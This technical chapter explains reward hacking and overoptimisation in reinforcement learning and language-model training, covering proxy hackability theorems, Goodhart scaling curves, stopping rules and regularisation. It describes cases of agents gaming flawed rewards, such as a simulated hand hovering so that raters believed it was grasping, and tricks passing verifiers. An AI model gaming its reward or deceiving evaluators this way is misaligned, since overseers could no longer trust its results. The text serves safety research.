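The main example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and earns a fixed reward for each. Suppose the owner values all three rooms equally, so the true rewards are (1, 1, 1). One proxy leaves out the kitchen, and another leaves out both the bedroom and the kitchen.

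| Rooms cleaned | True reward (1, 1, 1) | Proxy (1, 1, 0) | Proxy (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy (1, 1, 0) is unhackable. To raise its score, the robot must clean at least one more of the two rooms that count, which adds at least 1 to the true return. It can lose at most 1 by neglecting the kitchen, so raising the proxy score never lowers the true return. The robot may still never clean the kitchen, since it gets no reward for doing so.

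The proxy (1, 0, 0) is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. This is the only reversal among the 28 pairs of rows, so a designer who compared ten pairs at random would have a 36 per cent chance of finding it.

A proxy can also include every room but ignore differences in their importance. Suppose the true rewards are (1, 1.5, 2) and the proxy is (1, 1, 1), which just counts clean rooms. The best single room is worth 2 and the worst pair is worth 2.5, so cleaning more rooms is always better and the proxy is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, it is worth more than the attic and bedroom together, but the proxy still gives the pair the higher score. The proxy becomes unsafe when the kitchen's value passes 2.5. Because the proxy is (1, 1, 1) in both cases, the designer has to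 know roughly how much each room matters to tell whether it is safe.

### Why random policies make almost every proxy hackable

The proxy (1, 1, 0) was safe when the robot cleaned the same rooms on every run, but it is no longer safe if the robot can choose rooms at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic on half of its runs. It then switches to cleaning the attic on 60 per cent of its runs and never cleaning the kitchen. Its average proxy return rises from 0.5 to 0.6, while its average true return falls from 1.5 to 0.6. The robot can now clean the attic slightly more often while giving up the kitchen entirely, which was impossible when it had to clean each room either always or never.

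Skalse and colleagues prove that in every environment with a finite number of states and actions, two rewards are hackable over the set of all stochastic policies unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return.

The proof starts from the formula used earlier to find a reward for a small task, in which a policy's value is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. The value is linear in the visit counts, so a given change in the counts changes the value by the same amount, whatever the counts were before.

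The second ingredient is that, if a policy gives every action some probability in every state, small changes to those probabilities can shift its visit counts slightly in any direction the environment allows.

The last step is to find a direction that raises one return and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues do this by comparing the planes on which each return stays constant, but we can also think of each reward as an arrow that points in the direction in which its return rises fastest. First remove from each reward any part that adds the same amount to every policy's return, as a potential-based bonus does. Then scale both arrows to length 1, call them $u_{\text{proxy}}$ and $u_{\text{true}}$, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. If the visit counts shift in the direction $d = u_{\text{proxy}} - u_{\text{true}}$, the two returns change in proportion to

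$$u_{\text{proxy}} \cdot d = 1 - \cos\theta \qquad\qquad u_{\text{true}} \cdot d = \cos\theta - 1$$

Unless $\theta$ is zero, the first is positive and the second is negative, so the shift produces a reversal. If $\theta$ is zero, the arrows point the same way and both rewards rank all policies in the same order. The only other exception is a reward whose arrow has zero length, because that reward gives every policy the same return.

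For the true reward (1, 1, 1) and the proxy (1, 1, 0), the angle is about 35 degrees and $d$ is roughly (0.13, 0.13, −0.58). Moving the policy along $d$ therefore makes the robot clean the attic and bedroom a little more often and the kitchen much less. If the robot initially cleans each room on half of its runs, adding half of $d$ to those frequencies raises the proxy return from 1 to 1.13 and lowers the true return from 1.5 to 1.34.

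Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds even if we consider only policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best, or only policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state. Both sets still contain policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

### Finite sets and simplifications

A finite set of policies, such as the eight in the table, doesn't leave that room. Skalse and colleagues prove that a finite set always has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does. We can find one by gradually changing the true reward into its opposite. Some pair of policies must be the first to switch order, and just before they switch, they tie. The reward at that point is such a proxy, because it ranks those two policies equally and doesn't reverse the order of any pair.

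For example, we can start with true rewards of (1, 1.5, 2) and slowly raise the kitchen's reward. At 2.5, cleaning only the kitchen ties with cleaning the attic and bedroom, and every other pair of options keeps its order. Above 2.5, cleaning only the kitchen scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is the first reversal.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this result, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. The simplest case is a set of two policies, where any reward that doesn't score them equally ranks them either in the same order as the true reward or in the opposite order.

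A *simplification* is an unhackable proxy that can turn differences in the true reward into ties but must keep every existing tie. Counting clean rooms simplifies the rewards (1, 1.5, 2), because it merges eight different true returns into four levels. The proxy (1, 1, 0) is unhackable but doesn't simplify (1, 1, 1), because it separates cleaning the attic from cleaning the kitchen, which the owner values equally.

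Simplifying a reward can have side effects. Suppose the owner decides that the attic doesn't matter as long as the other two rooms are clean. Cleaning all three rooms must then give the same reward as cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen, which is possible only if the attic's reward is zero. The robot now gets nothing for cleaning the attic even when the other rooms are dirty. Some rewards have no useful simplification, because each existing tie between policies restricts how the reward can change. With enough different ties, the only changes left are multiplying the reward by a constant or making every policy equal.

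In *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later summary of the work, Skalse explains that slightly adjusting the true reward can produce a safe proxy for a finite set. He thinks this result is unlikely to help much in practice, because a designer who could write such a proxy would already have almost the whole true reward.

### How much the theorem should worry a designer

The theorem shows that a bad change exists, but not that training will produce it. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". One reason is that the definition treats the two rewards alike. A robot learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead, which would earn a low proxy return and a very high true one. Switching from that to washing dishes counts as a reversal, though a robot is unlikely to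 make that switch. Simple behaviours with a low proxy return and a high true return are a more realistic problem. They may appear early in training and lead the designer to trust the proxy, before further training replaces them with something worse.

The theorem also doesn't measure how serious a reversal is. Among small shifts of a given size that don't lower the proxy return, the worst one lowers the true return by $\sin\theta$ times as much as a shift aimed directly at lowering the true return. At 35 degrees this is 58 per cent, and at 1 degree it is less than 2 per cent. Both proxies are hackable, but the one at 1 degree might still be usable. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals in which the true returns differ by less than some tolerance, or counting how many pairs of policies the proxy puts in the wrong order.

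Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace the definition. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in the behaviour they are used to seeing. Average speed, for instance, is a reasonable measure of traffic flow among ordinary human drivers. Their definition therefore starts from a *base policy*. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under that policy, and reward hacking happens when optimising the proxy brings the true return below that of the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses this definition and notes that it is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

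To see the difference, suppose that training the cleaning robot on the proxy (1, 0, 0) makes it clean only the attic, for a true return of 1. If the base policy cleaned each room independently on a quarter of its runs, its true return was 0.75. Training raised the true return, so Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this hacking. If the base policy instead cleaned the attic on 20 per cent of its runs and each of the other rooms on 90 per cent, its true return was 2, and the same trained robot would count as hacking. This definition seems closer to what a designer cares about, but the result now depends on the choice of base policy, and one with a low true return makes almost any proxy look acceptable.

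In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a different threshold, the value people would get if nobody deployed the system, and call anything below it detrimental. They add that a robot that knocks over a vase falls below this threshold without causing a catastrophe, so they also measure how much of the benefit of past human activity the system undoes. Hackability can't make these distinctions, because both policies in a reversal may be better than having no robot, or both may be disasters.

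Skalse and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from their theorem, though they warn against relying on it too heavily. A reward written for a narrow task will be hackable if the true reward includes people's wider values, so using it can put those values at risk. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment. Designers can't use strict unhackability as a practical standard, because when random policies are included, a reward meets it only if it is useless or already ranks every policy correctly. It makes more sense to look for reversals that would do real harm and that training could plausibly reach.

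### A test for reversals

A designer can look for them without writing down the true reward. It is enough to be sure which of two behaviours is better:

1. List pairs of behaviours that have a clear ranking. Include doing nothing, what the system does now, and unreliable attempts at the right behaviour.
2. For each thing the reward pays for, add the worst behaviour that earns it and the best behaviour that doesn't. For the proxy (1, 0, 0), these are cleaning the attic alone and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is the one reversal among the 28 pairs.
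3. Run the actual reward code on both behaviours. Popov and colleagues' mistake was in the point from which they calculated the reward, and a designer who reasons about "the height of the brick" could easily miss it.
4. Mark each pair as correct, tied or reversed. If possible, record how much worse the worse behaviour is.
5. After any change to the reward, run the whole list again, because fixing one pair can reverse another.

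A short list for the Lego task might look like the one below. In the last column, the reward counts height only if the red brick is the right way up and lines up with the top of the blue one.

| Better behaviour | Worse behaviour | Height of underside | Height with both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks the red brick | Leaves it on the table | Correct | Correct |
| Stacks the red brick | Flips it over | Reversed | Correct |
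| Stacks it gently | Knocks the blue brick across the table, then stacks | Tied | Tied |

Like the reversal, the tie in the last row needs attention. The two behaviours score the same, so chance and the learning algorithm determine which one the agent learns. If the designer cares about rough handling, the reward has to include it.

Unreliable attempts belong on the list because a learner makes them before it can stack consistently. Popov and colleagues found another failure, in which the arm held on to the brick without stacking it because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Suppose an episode has 150 steps and the arm has the brick from step 50. It earns 0.25 per step for holding the brick and 1 per step once the bricks are stacked. Holding on to the end earns 25. Releasing the brick at step 80 earns 7.5, plus another 70 if the brick lands properly.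 A perfect stack therefore earns 77.5, so this pair passes the test. But an arm that succeeds only one time in five averages 21.5, which is less than the 25 it would earn by holding on, and a list with only perfect stacks would not show this.

### What such a list cannot rule out

Passing the test doesn't show that the reward is right. The list is a finite set of behaviours, so the theorem about finite sets applies. Unless the visit counts all lie on one line, some reward that differs from the true one will pass every comparison on the list. That reward will have reversals elsewhere once random policies are included.

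The designer may also rank a pair wrongly. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that learned a grasping task from people's judgements. The hand hovered between the camera and the object, so it looked to them as if it were grasping the object. Someone who ranked behaviours from the same video would make the same mistake, and the reward would seem to match their ranking perfectly.

Other failures come from the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from environments that leave open a glitch or shortcut, though it says the two overlap. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulated physics allowed. A designer who assumed normal physics would have had no reason to put sliding on the list. In such cases, designers usually need to repair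 the simulator, since the reward may be reasonable.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theorem to this problem. Even with a correct reward, a simulator that ranks some policies differently from reality will produce a reversal, unless all policies are equal in the simulator or in reality. The paper also gives a limit on how large reversals can be. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the simulator's probabilities for the next state are never off by more than 0.1 percentage points in total. With a discount rate of 0.9, the highest possible return is 10, and the two policies in a reversal cannot differ in return by more than 0.1 in both the simulator and reality. With a discount rate of 0.99, the highest return is 100 and the limit rises to 10. The permitted gap grows from 1 to 10 per cent of the highest return because small errors accumulate when the learner plans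 further ahead. The simulator may therefore agree well with reality on short behaviours but not on longer ones.

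## Deciding how far to optimise an imperfect reward

Testing pairs of behaviours removes some reversals from a reward, but others will remain, so the designer also has to decide how hard to train on it. A little training on a flawed reward often helps with the intended task, but further training can undo the gain. This pattern is known as *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) quotes its popular form, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and gives exams as an example. Results usually reflect what students know, but students under enough pressure may cheat, which raises their marks but not their knowledge.

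### How a good measure fails at the top

Suppose a program can produce many candidate behaviours. For 99% of them, the proxy score equals the true value, which is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10. The other 1% are exploits, with a true value of 0 and a proxy score of 11. The correlation between the two scores is 0.93, so a designer who checked a small random sample would probably trust the proxy.

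Now the program draws $n$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With no exploit among them, the winner's true value averages $10n/(n+1)$. With an exploit among them, the exploit wins. The average true value is therefore

$$0.99^n \times \frac{10n}{n+1}$$

| Candidates drawn | Chance that an exploit wins | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.06 | 4.95 |
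| 10 | 10% | 9.27 | 8.22 |
| 30 | 26% | 10.02 | 7.16 |
| 100 | 63% | 10.60 | 3.62 |
| 300 | 95% | 10.95 | 0.49 |

The true value peaks at 9 or 10 candidates. The proxy score keeps rising, so it gives the designer no warning.

Ordinary measurement error is less dangerous. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) consider a proxy score that is the true value $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then adds, on average, $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$ points of true value. If the variances are equal, the true value rises half as much as the proxy score, so more optimisation still helps. If the true value falls, there must be another cause, such as errors concentrated among the highest scorers.

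### Curves for learned reward models

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team used most of these labels to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a smaller model's score and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold reward.

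They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n* sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ responses as in the example above. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold reward was close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly it wears off, and both are fitted separately for each method. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance, which is four times the KL at the peak. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

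Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

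The experiment's main weakness is that the gold reward is itself a model. Laidlaw and colleagues, who later used a similar setup, did not train a language model directly on the gold reward because they found that this reward could be hacked too. The curves therefore show how two reward models diverge, and curves measured against human judgement might look different.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the curve's exact shape is less certain than its rise and fall.

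Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a given amount of preference data lets a designer go. They compare optimisation to picking the best item from a pile. The best of $N$ independent draws from a normal distribution beats the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and selecting it uses a KL of about $\log N$. But $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, so the data cannot guide a choice from a larger pile. With a KL budget of $K$, and a share $p$ of all responses relevant to any one prompt,

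$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

If $pM$ is 1,000, the gain is at most 3.9 standard deviations. With a thousand times as much data, the limit rises only to 5.4. In practice, the KL budget should grow in line with $\log(pM)$, because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted pattern accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. Designers still can't use it to decide exactly where to stop, because $p$ is hard to know and the formula gives only an upper limit on the gain, not a prediction of how far the true reward will fall if the proxy is bad.

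According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), collecting fresh human judgements during training and retraining the reward model on them slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. The survey also warns that an evaluator with better reasoning isn't necessarily harder to exploit.

### Sudden drops in more capable agents

Gao and colleagues' curves are smooth, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that performance can also collapse abruptly. They wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, COVID policy and blood glucose, and for the Atari game Riverraid. Some rewards gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some used a different measure of the same thing, and one measured only part of the road. They then trained networks of very different sizes on these rewards. The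 true reward fell as the networks grew in five of the nine cases, and it fell suddenly in four of those five.

In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which left its passengers stuck but let the more numerous cars on the highway keep their speed. In the COVID simulation, the proxy left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see many signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues counted the early restrictions as politically costly.

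Whether the glucose case counts as hacking is more debatable, because it depends on whose aims define the task. The proxy measured a patient's health risk, while the supposed true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more. Laidlaw and colleagues later studied the same problem with the roles reversed, so that health was the true reward and the proxy prioritised saving money.

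More capable networks don't always do worse. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks survived longer and scored more.

In most of the simulations, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated even when hacking occurred, as in the numerical example. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A designer therefore can't safely extrapolate from small networks, and has to measure true performance again after any large change in network size or training.

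These were small networks by today's standards, and later evidence on size is mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares Pan and colleagues' result with Gao and colleagues' finding that two sizes of language model overoptimised about equally when trained against the same reward model. It also cites a model with 6.9 billion parameters that overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. That model learned directly from people's choices, so its greater size may have helped it learn what people wanted as well as exploit mistakes.

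### Why the true return turns down, and when to stop

Karwowski and colleagues explain the downturn geometrically. The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and training on a proxy moves the policy through this solid in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. The true return rises too, as long as this direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true return fastest. Eventually the policy reaches a face and has to move along it, and in this new direction the true return may fall.

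Suppose a cleaning robot has time on each run to clean the attic or the kitchen, or it can stay idle.

| | Attic | Kitchen | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| True reward | 4 | 5 | 0 |

At first the robot cleans the attic, cleans the kitchen and stays idle on a third of its runs each, and the proxy and true returns are both 3. Subtracting the average proxy reward from each entry gives the direction of training, (2, 1, −3). The robot cleans both rooms more often until it is never idle. It then cleans the attic on 5/9 of its runs and the kitchen on 4/9, and the proxy return has risen to 4.56 and the true return to 4.44. With no idle runs left, training can raise the proxy return only by replacing kitchen runs with attic runs, which lowers the true return. If training continues, the proxy return reaches 5 and the true return falls to 4.

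The stopping rule needs an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the two arrows. It compares the proxy return gained at each step of training with the distance the visit counts move, and stops before the first step for which

$$\frac{V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \rho_{i+1} - \rho_i \rVert} < \sin\theta \,\lVert u \rVert$$

where $u$ is the proxy arrow at its full length. If a step makes an angle $\varphi$ with this arrow, the left side equals $\cos\varphi\,\lVert u \rVert$. Some true reward within $\theta$ of the proxy falls if $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$.

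For the robot, the arrow has length 3.74 and the angle is about 22 degrees, so the threshold is 1.39. The proxy gains 3.74 per unit of distance while idle time remains and 0.71 afterwards. Because 0.71 is below the threshold, the rule stops training when idle time runs out, which is the best point on this path, with a true return of 4.44. If the proxy had been exactly right, stopping there would have given up 0.44 of return. A designer who believed the angle was at most 10 degrees would have set the threshold at 0.65, continued training and lost 0.44 of true return.

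Karwowski and colleagues tested the idea on random pairs of rewards in small environments, including grids and branching trees. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. Given the correct angle, the rule prevented every fall, but it also gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. That is a large loss when about four in five experiments had no fall to prevent, and Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. They suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements or from the way the reward was learned, but an estimate that is too low removes the guarantee against a fall.

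### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues ask for a different piece of knowledge. Under the base policy in their definition of reward hacking, the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation $r$. They prove that a new policy's true return satisfies

$$\frac{\Delta V_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta V_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

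where $\Delta V$ is the change in return from the base policy and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each reward under that policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, $\chi^2$, measures how far the visit counts have moved. With visit counts scaled to add up to 1, it is the average of $\rho_\pi/\rho_{\text{base}} - 1$ over what the new policy does.

The formula comes from measuring both rewards in standard deviations and splitting the proxy into $r$ times the true reward and a remainder, which has variance $1 - r^2$ under the base policy. A shift in visit counts can raise the remainder's average by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, so any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

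In the example with exploits, a base policy that picks one candidate at random gives $r = 0.93$. Picking at random from the candidates with a proxy score above 5 keeps about half of them, so $\chi^2$ is 0.98. The formula guarantees an average true value of at least 6.49, and the actual average is 7.35. Always choosing an exploit makes exploits 100 times as common, so $\chi^2$ is 99. The guaranteed average then drops to −0.17, close to the actual average of 0.

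This suggests training on the proxy return minus $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The cautious policy then scores 6.50 and the exploit 0.27, although the exploit has the higher proxy score.

Standard training for language models penalises changes in the probabilities of actions instead. This makes no difference when a model writes a single reply, which Laidlaw and colleagues treat as one action. In longer tasks, small changes in action can add up. Suppose a controller makes an irreversible mistake with a probability of 0.1 per cent at each step, and training raises this to 1 per cent. The action probabilities barely change, but over 300 steps the share of runs with the mistake rises from 26 to 95 per cent. In the glucose simulation, a policy that often gave slightly less insulin than the base policy left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

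Chi-squared also penalises rare behaviour more heavily than KL. An action that becomes 100 times as common adds $\log 100$, or 4.6, to the KL average each time it occurs, but 99 to the chi-squared average.

The table gives median true rewards from Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model |
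|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on visit counts | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, and penalising visit counts worked better in every column. But the comparison uses the best penalty strength for each method, which would be harder to choose for a designer who can't observe the true reward.

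The method needs a base policy that already behaves tolerably and an estimate of $r$, which the designer might get by asking people to score a sample of that policy's behaviour. It gives up improvements that would require acting very differently from the base policy. In the pandemic simulation, the penalised policy was still much worse than one trained on the true reward. A strong penalty would also discourage good but unexpected actions, such as AlphaGo's 37th move.

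### Treating the written reward as evidence

The methods so far keep the proxy as the objective and limit how hard the learner optimises it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the written reward as an observation about the true one, as *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) explains. The learner considers which environments the designer had in mind and estimates the probability of each true reward that could have led the designer to choose the written reward.

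A designer writes a reward of −1 per move while thinking only of rooms without vases. The robot considers it equally likely that the designer's true reward for breaking a vase is −10 or 0. In a room without vases, the written reward works equally well in both cases, so it provides no evidence about vases and the probabilities stay at 1/2. Later the robot meets a vase that would take two extra moves to go round. Driving through it carries an expected penalty of 5, compared with 2 for the extra moves, so the robot goes round, whereas a robot that took the written reward literally would drive through.

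The result changes if the designer had been looking at the 3 by 3 grid with the vase in the centre. Suppose they chose between writing −1 per move and writing the same reward with a penalty of 10 for the vase, and were more likely to write the reward that produced better behaviour:

$$P(\text{written reward} \mid \text{true reward}) \propto e^{V_{\text{true}}/2}$$

Here $V_{\text{true}}$ is the true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces. Suppose breaking the vase lowers the true return by 10. A robot trained without the penalty, choosing evenly among the six shortest paths, has a true return of −10.67, compared with −4 for one trained with it. A designer who cared about the vase would leave out the penalty only about 3 per cent of the time. If vases didn't matter, the two rewards would be equally good and the designer would leave it out half the time. Given a reward without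 the penalty, the probability that vases matter therefore falls from 50 to 6 per cent by Bayes' rule. The expected reduction in return from breaking a vase is then 0.64, so the robot drives through it.

The method therefore protects against situations the designer had not considered, but it can misread something they overlooked in a situation they did consider. It also needs a list of possible true rewards that includes the right one, a model of how designers make mistakes, and a record of the environments they had in mind. Its protection sometimes makes the robot take a detour that nobody wanted. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* asks the designer to write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines these as independent observations of the true reward. This made the designer's job easier and improved overall performance.

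A cruder approach is to distrust rewards that several estimates disagree about. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes training several reward models and using their disagreement as a practical way to reduce overoptimisation. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action by

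$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\,\sigma_m + \beta\,\sigma_h)}$$

where $\mu$ is the action's average estimated value, $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among the learner's own value estimates, and $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among people's ratings. The other three symbols set the strength of the discount. If the weighted uncertainty in the denominator is 1, an action worth 8 counts as 4, and a certain 6 is better.

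Singha reports 93.6 per cent fewer visits to deceptive "trap" cells on a 10 by 10 grid, but the evidence is weak. The raters were simulated, and two tables for grids of that size list 10 visits and 274 visits for the new method. The learner's average reward in the second table was only 1.23, although reaching the goal was worth 10, so avoiding traps may have made it worse at the task. The method also assumes that rewards are most wrong where estimates disagree most, but the people fooled by the hovering simulated hand could all have agreed and still been wrong.

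### When the agent can bring about almost anything

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that for a sufficiently capable agent, no realistic amount of care in writing the reward would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. The argument applies to rewards that judge only outcomes and that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. Random behaviour is usually harmless in this setting because causing a catastrophe takes competence. For example, a robot with untrained controls falls over. But a highly capable agent that maximises a reward unrelated to what people want might rearrange the world into something they would hate.

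The main theorem gives a minimum for the information about people's preferences, in bits, that a safe reward must contain:

$$\text{bits} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\; D(v \,\|\, u)$$

Here $v$ is the lowest acceptable average true reward, and $u$ is slightly above what an agent achieves by optimising an unrelated reward. $D$ is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with these probabilities. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and the *attainability* $p$ is the highest of these chances. The factor $1/p$ appears because the reward must rank several safe outcomes, so that if the first turns out to be impossible, the agent aims for the next, and so on until it reaches one it can achieve.

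With $v = 0.5$, $u = 0.001$ and $p = 10^{-6}$, the minimum is about 4 million bits. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million choices, which is a lot but perhaps not impossible. The paper's own example requires far more information, since describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But unless safe outcomes are extremely rare, pointing to one takes far less information than describing it in full. If one in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough. How worrying the theorem is therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

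It also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about a similar one. A second theorem assumes that the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, which replaces $p$ with the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. The paper predicts that this will help little, because it assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. That seems too pessimistic for many tasks. Someone who wants a vase left whole doesn't care exactly where the dust settles, and the robot can nearly always leave the vase intact with the dust in some arrangement. If the most attainable group could be reached in one environment out of ten, the minimum in the example would fall from 4 million bits to 40.

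The argument also weakens if the designer can correct the reward after seeing what the agent does, or if the agent asks about outcomes it is unsure of. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* suggests both, and leaves open when they would be enough. It also proves that, under a mild condition, even a reward with very little information can improve on uninformed behaviour if the designer limits the agent's optimisation by the right amount. The theorem doesn't specify that amount, so the designer still has to find it.

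Many current systems train for a limited time and then run with fixed parameters, so they are not explicitly maximising a reward when people use them. Some researchers worry that such systems may still behave as if they were, a question the paper leaves to future work.

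## Checking answers and checking steps in language-model training

The learned reward models in the previous section estimate what people would prefer. In mathematics and programming, a designer can often check the output directly instead, using a program that compares the language model's final answer with a known one or runs its code against a set of tests. Researchers call training with such checks *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Every attempt that passes the check gets the same reward, whether it solves the problem or passes by luck or by a trick.

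### False passes and false failures

A verifier makes a *false pass* when it rewards a wrong attempt and a *false failure* when it gives nothing to a right one. Even a low rate of false passes matters when right attempts are rare. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard problem and gets 10 right. The verifier passes all 10, but also passes 10 per cent of the 90 wrong attempts. Training then reinforces 19 attempts, and 9 of them are wrong. The same verifier does much better on easier problems:

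| Right attempts out of 100 | Wrong attempts that pass | Share of rewarded attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 91% |
| 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 50 | 5 | 9% |
| 90 | 1 | 1% |

False failures increase the share of rewarded attempts that are wrong. If the verifier also rejected 5 of the 10 right attempts, 9 of the 14 rewarded attempts would be wrong.

The harm this does depends on which wrong answers pass. If every wrong answer has the same 10 per cent chance of passing, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.1 on average. The model still does best by being right, though the gap in reward shrinks from 1 to 0.9. In general, the gap is 1 minus the sum of two error rates, the chance of passing a wrong answer and the chance of rejecting a right one. Random errors therefore slow learning but don't reverse it unless the two rates add up to more than 1.

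Now suppose the 9 false passes all come from one trick that always works. The trick and the right answer earn the same reward, like strategies A and B in the earlier example of a tie. If that learner has one score for each kind of attempt, right answers rise from 10 to 67 per cent of attempts, and the trick from 9 to 32 per cent, by the time the verifier rejects only 1 per cent. If the trick had started at 10 per cent and right answers at 9, the trick would have risen to 67 per cent and right answers to 32.

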